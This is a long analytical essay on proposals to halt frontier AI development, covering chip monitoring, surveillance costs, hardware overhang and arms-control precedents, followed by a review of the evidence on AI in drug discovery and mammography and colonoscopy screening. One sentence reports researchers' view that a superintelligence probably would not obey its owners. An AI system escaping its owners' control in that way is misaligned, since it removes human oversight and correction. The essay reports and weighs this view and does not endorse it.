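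American politics may be moving faster. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in November's midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reproduces polling by David Shor, who found that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action on AI, even after he reminded voters of the risk from China. But that action could be much less than a halt, and respondents ranked AI only 22nd among 39 issues.

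Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a report on catastrophic AI risk for the US government, think a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. They told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that they expect the two leaders to negotiate directly after an AI disaster that kills many people. They want enforcement tools ready by then, because the United States couldn't confidently verify today that China had stopped. In their view, political support for a halt could come suddenly, but the technology for checking compliance would still take years to develop. The plan is grim because it relies on a disaster large enough to frighten both leaders but small enough to survive.

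### How much surveillance a halt would need

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, was on the November panel with Hendrycks. According to Constantin, he said that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". From the outside, a computer training a forbidden model looks much like one doing something else.

Campaigners reply that frontier training currently needs thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to monitor than computers in general. MIRI's *Summary* of the proposed agreement explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they leave a few factories. Most existing AI computing power is in a small number of large data centres, which use enough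 electricity to be hard to hide.

Several groups have suggested ways to make the monitoring less intrusive. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes chips that report to an international agency how much computing they do. Barnett wants chips to confirm their location before they work. An October 2026 working paper by more than two dozen researchers, which co-authors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday explained to Nautilus, goes further. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Nobody would need to monitor how owners use these chips, because the chips would be physically unable to train such models efficiently.

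These ideas answer much of Hodak's objection for new chips, but less of it for chips already in use. Smugglers have moved AI chips across borders without leaving records, and governments may refuse to open military data centres to foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose using supply records, electricity data, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to look for hidden chips. They expect voluntary declarations to fail because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

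Barnett suggests that, as a last resort if the monitoring tools proved unreliable, states switch off their chips and let rivals' inspectors confirm that they are off. Users would then lose access to existing models too, including any hospitals that relied on those chips. Most campaigners promise that current AI would stay available during a halt, but they can keep that promise only if inspectors can distinguish running a model from training one. Barnett says the tools for this still have to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations and must withstand attacks by states.

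Progress in algorithms makes surveillance harder every year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. As a hypothetical example, if a dangerous model needed 10,000 chips today, then at the slowest rate developers would need about 1,100 chips after two years, 41 after five and 14 after six, which is below MIRI's limit of 16. At the fastest rate, they would need only three after two years. Governments would have to inspect smaller and smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes.

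Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. That is their main reason for restricting research, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower programmes.

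A halt would require states to question scientists about their ideas and forbid some of them to publish, though it wouldn't require states to watch everyone, at least at first. A government with these powers could use them against its critics. Scher and colleagues admit this danger, but respond that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a worse concentration of power. That comparison assumes that the superintelligence would obey its owners. Scher and colleagues think it probably wouldn't, so on their own view the main argument for accepting the surveillance has to be the risk of extinction.

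Hodak's objection also counts against some alternatives to a halt. Barnett argues that a government that wants high assurance of others' compliance needs largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI development as to stop it. Amodei's plan for global coordination would face this problem, because he also worries that authoritarian governments would secretly break an agreement. A less demanding rule, such as making companies liable for damage, would need less surveillance but offer less protection.

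### The jump when a halt ends

A halt could make the eventual danger worse if everything except training continued. Suppose governments stop large training runs for five years while the world's supply of suitable chips doubles every year. When the halt ends, developers would have 32 times as much computing power. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, every operation would achieve 243 times as much. Together, these changes would allow a training run nearly 7,800 times as effective as the last one. Without a halt, developers would have made that increase in many steps and could have studied the models along the way. McAleese lists this build-up, known as a hardware overhang, among the factors that could increase the risk from AI.

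The size of the jump depends on what the halt covers. Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict chip design and research on algorithms as well as training, so less progress in either would build up during the halt. The ten-year plan for new chips would stop the supply of training hardware from growing. MIRI's proposed limits can change while the agreement is in force, so states could raise them gradually and examine each generation of models before allowing the next.

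Hendrycks's pause is more vulnerable to this objection. If companies keep selling access to their models, they will probably keep buying chips, and many of those chips could also train the next model when the pause ends. Banning the research and the chips would shrink the jump, but those bans need the most surveillance. Campaigners can answer either objection fairly well, but it is much harder to answer both with the same halt.

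A six-month pause avoids most of the problem because little builds up in that time, but it also gives alignment researchers little time to work. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough.

### What arms control suggests

Barnett's favourite precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's nuclear sites although neither trusted the other. They show that rivals will accept intrusive checks when they fear the alternative more. But such arrangements can break down for unrelated reasons, as when Russia suspended its participation in the last of these treaties, New START, in 2023 because of the conflict over Ukraine.

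Other agreements had worse problems. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for almost two decades. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but, despite inspectors and sanctions, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The history of arms control suggests that monitoring chips is feasible but that monitoring research may not be. Large data centres, like missile sites, are expensive, visible from above and hard to move. Research on algorithms is more like research on germs, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building and much of the same knowledge has innocent uses. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that developers need, so a halt that controlled only chips would probably weaken within years.

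Meindertsma prefers the examples of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the ban on blinding laser weapons. Both succeeded, but states gave up much less than they would by halting AI development. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals, and armies had hardly begun to use the lasers. States have no substitute for advanced AI, and many officials expect it to determine which country is the most powerful.

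Every agreement also needs a response to cheating. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and Barnett thinks military force might be necessary in extreme cases. A threat to destroy a data centre might deter a small country, but it's hardly credible against China or the United States, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. According to Observer, Hendrycks and two co-authors warned in 2025 that an unchecked race between the great powers could end in a standoff like nuclear deterrence, in which each state would sabotage any rival project that came close to dominance. They called this "Mutual Assured A.I. Malfunction". A halt that rested on such threats would itself be dangerous, so a durable one probably needs both China and the United States to want it.

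Barnett wants governments to keep open the option of halting development, not to halt it immediately. They would do this by finding existing chips, preventing chip production from spreading to more countries, paying for research on monitoring, and requiring companies to report what their models can do. He recommends starting early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first that is too dangerous to train.

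Some opponents of a general halt support parts of this. On 30 November Amodei backed a proposal to track Nvidia's chips more closely after they are sold abroad, and asked Congress to let the government temporarily stop the development of a model that becomes too powerful to contain easily. The Business Times reports that lawmakers were negotiating over the export measures and might add them to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026.

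## What AI has done for drug discovery, and how much faster it could get

Opponents of a halt assume that AI will bring large medical benefits. In drug development, most of the benefit so far has come before the first human trial. Large drug companies say that AI has halved the time some early work takes. But by late 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any AI-designed drug, and too few of these drugs had finished the larger trials for anyone to know whether they work more often than other drugs.

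### What AI does at each stage

To choose a target, researchers run AI models over genetic data, tissue samples and published papers. They might look for a gene that is far more active in scarred lungs than in healthy ones. Novartis says AI tools helped it find five targets that it prioritised for kidney disease, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). AI can list possible targets quickly, but companies don't know whether a target is right until a drug that acts on it has helped patients, which they usually find out in phase 2 trials.

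The next task is to determine the target's shape, because most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, according to NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years*, whereas determining a single structure in a laboratory can take months or years. A predicted shape shows a chemist where a molecule might attach, but not whether blocking that protein will help a patient.

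Chemists then need a molecule that fits. Siddhartha Mukherjee, an oncologist who runs the drug-discovery company Manas AI, puts the number of possible small molecules at 10<sup>24</sup>, far too many to make and test (Hindustan Times, *‘AI speeding up drug design; next step is faster, cheaper medicines’*). Some AI models score molecules that chemists already know about, which is how scientists at MIT found that halicin kills many drug-resistant bacteria. Other models propose new molecules. Insilico Medicine used one to design six molecules against a protein called DDR1 in 21 days. *Digital Alchemy*, a review of the field, reports that four were potent in laboratory tests and two worked in cells.

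Chemists spend much of this stage on repeated rounds of designing, making and testing batches of molecules. Novo Nordisk told reporters that AI had cut the number of rounds from about eight to three and the length of each from eight weeks to four. If the rounds run one after another, that reduces the work from about 64 weeks to 12.

Mukherjee claims much more for his own company. He says that designing a molecule used to take seven or eight years and now takes three to four months. His example is daraxonrasib, a drug for pancreatic cancer. A human researcher needed about ten years to find the pocket it fits, and the company's algorithm found the same pocket in two hours. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the developers already knew there was a pocket to find.

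Researchers also use AI models trained on earlier compounds to predict whether a new molecule will dissolve, reach the right tissue or have toxic effects such as liver damage, so chemists can discard bad candidates before making them. But in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*, Rawat reports that Alex Devereson, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, attributes around a quarter of mid- and late-stage failures to unintended effects elsewhere in the body, which current models struggle to predict. Even predicting those effects perfectly would leave about three quarters of these failures.

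AI can help choose patients for human trials. Suppose a drug works well in 30% of people with a disease and does nothing for the rest. In a trial that enrolled both groups, the average benefit would be only 30% of the full effect. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the inverse square of the average effect, so a trial that enrolled only people who respond would need about an eleventh as many. The company would have to examine more than three people for each one it enrolled, but the total examined would still be less than a third of the number needed for the mixed trial. This saving depends on knowing in advance who will respond, which is not currently possible for many diseases.

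Companies have also begun to use AI in running trials. Sanofi says it saved at least a year on lunsekimig, an asthma treatment, because an AI-enabled analysis let it skip a dose-selection study. AstraZeneca has a deal with Oracle to make it simpler to select and enrol trial patients, according to newmoney's *Θα θεραπεύσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον καρκίνο σε 10 χρόνια;*. A more radical idea is to replace the comparison group with past or simulated patients, so that everyone in the trial gets the new drug. Mukherjee warns that bias in the data would carry over into the result. If the past patients had worse general care, for example, a useless drug would appear to work.

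These uses are most advanced in the stages of drug development that take the least time. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* reports that development takes 10 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years for the clinical part alone. Cancer drugs take longer. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that they spend an average of 10.8 years in the three trial phases and have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Mukherjee calls phase 2, the riskiest phase, a "coin flip" that AI has not changed, and says his company's new medicines are now "getting blocked at the pinch point" of human testing.

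### How AI-derived drugs have done in patients

The best evidence that AI can find a useful drug comes from rentosertib, which Insilico developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason and patients gradually lose the ability to breathe. Insilico used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug entered phase 1 trials about 30 months after Insilico identified the target, compared with three to six years for conventional programmes, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*.

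Insilico then ran a phase 2a trial, a small early study of safety and effect, with 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Doctors randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo.

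A gain is striking in a disease where patients normally get worse. But each of the two groups had fewer than 20 people, and the margins of error are wide. The average change could plausibly have been a gain of 11 to 186 millilitres on the drug, and anything from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 on the placebo. A rough calculation from those margins puts the true difference between the groups at between slightly below zero and about 250 millilitres. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that people live with for years. Insilico says it has started a phase 3 trial in China, which should show whether the effect is real.

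Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is further along in testing. In a phase 2b trial of 259 patients, 68% of those taking 15 milligrams a day had at least a 75% improvement in their symptoms after 12 weeks, compared with 6% of those on a placebo. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had worked better than both a placebo and an existing pill, apremilast, in two phase 3 trials.

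People disagree about whether AI designed zasocitinib. Nimbus Therapeutics found the molecule with software from Schrödinger, which simulates the physics of how a molecule binds to a protein and uses machine learning to extend the results to many more candidates. Some lists of AI drugs include it for that reason, while other people consider it a success for computational chemistry, a field decades older than the current AI boom. AI did not discover the drug's target, a protein called TYK2. Bristol Myers Squibb already had an approved psoriasis drug that acts on it. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help chemists make a better molecule for a known target, but it doesn't show that AI can find new targets.

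Several other candidates have failed. Recursion, whose chief executive opposed the 2023 pause, used AI to match an existing compound, REC-994, to a disease of blood vessels in the brain, but dropped it after disappointing efficacy results. Exscientia stopped human trials of a cancer drug it had designed with AI when a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that kind had limited effect. BenevolentAI cut staff after its lead drug failed. Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS never got past phase 1, according to PharmaVoice. Most drugs fail, so a few failures don't show that AI makes bad ones. However, the problem for Recursion and Exscientia was whether their drugs helped patients, which faster design doesn't solve.

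Rawat is right that no AI-designed drug has FDA clearance, but AI has already helped bring one approved treatment to patients. In February 2020 researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to search for existing drugs that might help against Covid-19, and proposed the arthritis pill baricitinib. In a later trial of about 1,500 hospital patients, 8% of those who took it died within 28 days, compared with 13% on a placebo. The FDA authorised it for emergency use in November 2020 and approved it fully in 2022. Finding a new use for an old drug is much quicker than inventing a new one, because others have already done the safety work.

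### Whether these drugs succeed more often

A handful of cases can't show whether AI improves a drug's odds of success, so researchers have tried to count all of them. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) looked at drugs from biotech companies founded around AI. By the end of 2023, 24 of their AI-discovered molecules had completed phase 1 and 21 had succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. This 88% success rate is well above the industry average of 52% from 2011 to 2020. With only 24 molecules, the underlying rate could be between about 69% and 96%, but even the bottom of that range is above the average.

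In phase 2, around 40% of a smaller number of molecules succeeded. Jayatunga and colleagues regard that as similar to the historical average, but it would be a substantial improvement on the Biotechnology Innovation Organization's figure of 29%. Researchers would need results from about 140 drugs to distinguish a true rate of 40% from one of 29% with reasonable confidence. According to IntuitionLabs, an analysis presented at a cancer conference in 2026 found that 117 AI-enabled drugs had entered human trials, but only eight had completed phase 2.

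IQVIA (2026), which sells data and trial services to drugmakers, made a fairer comparison between small companies' AI-enabled programmes and other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. It put the phase 1 success rate of the AI-enabled programmes at 75% over the latest three years and called the benefit "tantalizing". In the same report, IQVIA found that development across the industry was taking as long as at any time in the past decade. Any time AI has saved in the laboratory hasn't yet shortened the average time a drug takes to reach patients, though most drugs finishing development now were started before these tools existed.

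The phase 1 advantage may have little to do with AI's skill. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies call a molecule "AI-discovered" whether AI designed it from start to finish or only helped to identify it. Companies also report many of the results themselves, and they have more reason to announce a success than a failure.

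If AI really does raise phase 1 success from 52% to 88%, and later success rates stay the same, about 130 of every 1,000 drugs would reach the market instead of 79. But a drug can be safe and still not work. If AI mostly helps such drugs pass phase 1, more of them will fail in phase 2, after companies have spent more money on them.

### How much time AI could save

Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, has given one of the few forecasts detailed enough to check. He predicted in a Financial Times interview (*Novartis rejects AI industry hopes to cure cancer*, 2026) that AI would cut the average development time from 12 years to eight within a decade. According to newmoney's *Novartis*, he thinks AI can already save up to two of the four years companies typically spend on early discovery. He also hopes the share of drugs that succeed after entering human trials will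 rise from 8% to 12%.

By his numbers, a drug that takes 12 years to develop spends four in early discovery and eight in later stages, mostly human trials.

| What AI changes | Early discovery | Later stages | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | none |
| Discovery takes half as long | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| Discovery takes no time at all | 0 years | 8 years | 8 years | 4 years |
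| Discovery takes half as long, later stages a quarter less | 2 years | 6 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| Everything takes half as long | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | 6 years |

Halving the four-year discovery stage would shorten the twelve-year total by only a sixth, to ten years. Narasimhan's forecast of eight years would also require the later stages to shrink by two years. If AI speeds up discovery by a factor *a* and the later stages by a factor *b*, the total is 4/*a* + 8/*b* years. If the later stages don't speed up (*b* = 1), no improvement in discovery can bring the total below eight years. Speeding up the whole process tenfold would mean a total of 1.2 years, so the later stages would have to run almost seven times as fast even if discovery took no time.

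Narasimhan doesn't expect anything like that. ynet reports that he thinks companies will still have to test drugs in animals and then in people, because scientists understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body. Drug development could speed up much more if regulators became convinced that a model could predict a drug's behaviour in the body with high confidence, since they could then ask for fewer trials.

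The higher success rate he hopes for matters about as much as the time saved. Raising it from 8% to 12% would give patients 50% more drugs from the same number of trials. The improvement would most obviously come from Phase 2, where the success rate would have to rise from 29% to about 44% if nothing else changed.

### The case for a tenfold speed-up

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects powerful AI to make as much progress in biology in its first five to ten years as human biologists would make in 50 to 100. He defines powerful AI as systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields, can run experiments by giving instructions to people and machines, and exist in millions of copies.

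Amodei bases his tenfold estimate on where progress in biology comes from. He thinks a small number of breakthroughs drive most of it, and many of these are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. A few researchers make a surprising share of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests to him that talent is scarce. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Scientists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR for some 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. Amodei thinks that if millions of brilliant AI researchers were looking for such connections, breakthroughs could come at least ten times as often.

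Amodei concedes several limits in the essay. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. Good data are often missing, and no amount of intelligence can replace them. Some systems are too complicated to predict. Laws and clinical trials also slow progress, and people may not want to change them. Amodei expects AI to get around some of these limits over time by designing better experiments, but he doesn't think it can remove them all.

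He argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so companies need thousands of patients to detect a small benefit. A drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. He cites the Covid-19 vaccines, which reached the public in less than a year. Governments sped up supply by paying for factories before the results came in. The trials finished quickly partly because the vaccines worked so well, but also because the virus was infecting huge numbers of people. A company testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease still has to wait for people in the comparison group to decline, however good its drug is.

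Amodei's claim is about how many discoveries scientists make in a year, while the 12-year drug example is about how long each one takes to reach a patient. A factory can produce ten times as many cars a day without building each car faster. Likewise, if AI gave the industry ten times as many good drugs to test, patients could eventually get ten times as many new treatments a year, even if each still took eight years to test. The length of trials is therefore a strong objection to promising cures by a certain date, but a weaker one to the idea that AI could greatly increase medical progress in the long run.

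Trials would still need enough doctors, money and willing patients. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and AI supplies 1,000. Companies would have to choose which 100 to test, and patients would gain only if those were better than the drugs companies would have tested without AI. Choosing well means predicting which drugs will work in people, which AI hasn't yet shown it can do. A tenfold gain would require hospitals to run far more trials or AI to become much better at making that prediction.

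### Why drug executives are sceptical

Amodei has since made his forecast sound more definite. In November 2026 he said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", NDTV reports. Hassabis said in April 2025 that AI might help to cure all diseases, perhaps within ten years, according to Xataka's *Los consejeros delegados de las farmacéuticas no se creen que la IA*. In January 2025 he had expected his own company, Isomorphic Labs, to begin trials of AI-designed drugs by the end of that year, but by September it hadn't started and he wouldn't give a new date, according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Says AI Could Shorten Drug Discovery From Years to Months*.

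Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, told the Wall Street Journal about a technology executive who expected AI to cure 90% of human disease in seven years. "That's complete BS," Leiden said, according to Mint. Vertex had around 50 AI companies analyse its data on 10,000 compounds, and none of them produced a working drug. Leiden still finds AI useful as a scientist's "co-pilot".

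Pascal Soriot, who runs AstraZeneca, thinks it is "maybe a little bit of a jump" to say AI will cure cancer, according to Rawat. George Yancopoulos, chief scientific officer of Regeneron, expects AI to assist in the laboratory but not to "miraculously come in and tell us how to do things". Aliza Apple, who runs Eli Lilly's programme for sharing its AI models with smaller firms, thinks people who promise to cure every disease should start by curing one, Ya Libnan reports.

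Vertex's reply is the only one based on a test, and that test used existing tools. Amodei is forecasting what much more powerful systems will do, so he could accept Leiden's result and keep his prediction, but this also makes the prediction hard to check. The 10,000 compounds may also have contained no good drug to find. The drug companies have a reason to play AI down, because Anthropic is setting up laboratories and buying small biotech firms, and may become a competitor. Yet they are also spending heavily on AI. AstraZeneca paid the AI company Insitro $40 million upfront in a deal that could eventually be worth about $1.5 billion, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought AI was useless.

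Narasimhan expects the truth to lie "somewhere in the middle", and the evidence on how fast individual drugs can be developed supports him more than Amodei. At the usual pace, most new drugs that reach patients before 2035 will be ones already in human trials. In March 2026 researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in clinical testing, up only about 12 from eight months earlier, and most were at an early stage. If 8% of them reach the market, patients will get around ten new drugs, or about fifteen at the 12% rate Narasimhan hopes for.

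## What AI has done for disease detection

The best evidence that AI helps doctors detect disease comes from breast screening, where a large randomised trial found that radiologists with AI detected more cancers and read far fewer images. Nobody has yet shown that AI screening prevents deaths. These screening tools are narrow AI, so a halt on training frontier models would not stop their use.

### How AI reads a mammogram

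In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, because one may notice a tumour that the other misses. Most images show nothing wrong, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. AI can sort the images so that the second radiologist looks only at the ones more likely to show cancer.

The Swedish MASAI trial used a program called Transpara to give each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists looked at the image without the marks first, then switched them on. In one woman's mammogram, the program circled a mass that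 turned out to be a 5-millimetre cancer.

The program gave an extra warning for roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations. The researchers told radiologists to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but the radiologists made the final decision and called back only 39% of the women. Following every warning would have led to many more false alarms.

### The Swedish trial

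Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to screening with AI or to the usual two readings without it. A computer assigned each woman to a group after her mammogram, so neither she nor the staff who took the images could influence the choice. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

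| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from published rates) | about 82 | about 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, an increase of 29% (margin of error 9% to 51%). They did 44% fewer readings, with almost no change in the number of false alarms. At half a minute each, the readings saved would have taken about 400 hours.

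Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group had more cancers to find. But Hernström and colleagues tested one AI program on images from one make of machine, in a region where radiologists call back few women even without AI. Other screening programmes might get more false alarms from the same software.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then reported the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% lower, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did. So radiologists can do far less reading without missing many more dangerous cancers, but the trial doesn't show that AI reduces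 interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) overstated the result by describing the 12% as a reduction that AI screening had "achieved".

Gommers and colleagues also found a statistically significant rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. It rises even when the extra cancers found would never have caused harm, so it does not measure benefit directly. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%, so most of the improvement came from finding extra cancers at screening.

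### The German study

The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The sites used software from Vara, a company that employed some of the authors. Vara had trained it on more than two million images, using biopsy results and radiologists' reports to identify which contained cancer.

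The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net", which alerted radiologists when they had judged an examination clear but the software had rated it among the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist could then look again and accept or reject the warning. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In the same group, they also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

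Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, so assignment to groups was not random. Some radiologists used it to read the images tagged as normal, then went back to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. This left the comparison group with more examinations that were likely to show cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. After the correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. With AI, they called back slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and radiologists using AI called back more women, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Several checks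 supported the correction, but the claim that AI caused no extra callbacks depends entirely on that correction.

The German study is therefore weaker evidence than the Swedish trial that AI causes the improvement. But it included 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers, which suggests that the gain in detection isn't limited to a few Swedish clinics.

### Whether the extra cancers mattered

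In Sweden, radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screening rounds. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, these "interval cancers" should have fallen by about 76. Chance may account for some of the gap. Most of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or would never have caused problems (finding the latter is called overdiagnosis).

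Later screening rounds could help distinguish between these explanations. If AI only found cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group in the next round, and the two groups' totals should converge. If many of the extra cancers were harmless, the AI group's total should stay higher.

The biggest worry is in situ cancer, in which abnormal cells haven't yet spread into the surrounding tissue. Some cases become invasive and others never do, but doctors usually treat them because they can't be sure which will. Radiologists in Sweden found 68 cases with AI and 45 without. The breakdown by grade is fairly reassuring, because each group had three low-grade cases, the most likely to be harmless, and about half of the increase was in high-grade cases, which often become invasive.

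In Germany, in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women (68% before rounding), while invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, which could have been chance. More than half of the extra cancers in Germany were in situ, compared with 23 of the 76 in Sweden. Eisemann and colleagues say that only years of follow-up will show how much of the German increase is overdiagnosis.

An expert panel was more confident, writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the Swedish results suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis", because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. But a harmless cancer is also likely to be small and to stay out of the lymph nodes. Among invasive cancers in the Swedish trial, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive, from 67 to 100. The results for triple-negative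 cancers, an aggressive type, support the panel's view better. Radiologists found 16 with AI and six without, and few people would call such cancers harmless, although the numbers are small.

### Whether AI screening saves lives

Mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes it as the only screening test shown to do so, so it is reasonable to expect some benefit from finding more cancers early. The added benefit of AI is unknown, because neither the Swedish nor the German researchers have reported its effect on deaths. Longer survival after diagnosis wouldn't show that AI prevents deaths, because earlier diagnosis lengthens that period even if patients die no later.

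If AI screening reduces deaths, the first sign would probably be fewer large tumours. In the Swedish trial, the women screened with AI had 82 cancers larger than 2 centimetres, 44 found at screening and 38 between rounds. The other group had 96, with 48 found at screening and 48 between rounds. The difference favours AI, but chance could easily have produced it.

A trial would have to be enormous to show whether AI reduces deaths. Suppose one in ten of the roughly 355 cancers in the Swedish comparison group proves fatal, causing about 35 deaths. If AI prevented a tenth of them, the AI group would have three or four fewer deaths, but chance alone typically moves a number of that size by about six in either direction. Researchers would need around 1,500 deaths in each group, more than 40 times as many, to detect such a benefit reliably. They could reach that number partly by following women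 for longer, but by then hospitals would probably have replaced the software.

The saving in radiologists' time is much better established. A programme short of radiologists could use that time to screen women who would otherwise wait, and mammography is already proven to benefit them. Screening them sooner may matter more than detecting the extra cancers.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs mark suspected growths on the live video. Researchers usually judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

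AI raised this rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points across 20 randomised trials, according to an analysis cited in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Results vary between trials. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* reports a randomised trial that found no significant improvement and contrasts it with an Italian trial in which the rate rose from 40% to 54%.

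Doctors' experience may explain part of the disagreement. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The share of examinations in which the seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Among the six who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, it went from 28.3% to 26.7%, which isn't a significant change. A hospital with mostly senior doctors might therefore gain little from AI.

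Budzyń and colleagues asked whether doctors who get used to AI become worse without it. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for a trial in which the appointment date determined whether the software was on, so doctors used AI on some days and worked without it on others. They compared 648 colonoscopies from the days without AI with 795 that the same doctors had done in the three months before AI arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

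The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the drop, a doctor who used to find adenomas in 28 of every 100 patients would miss them in about six of those 28 when the software was off.

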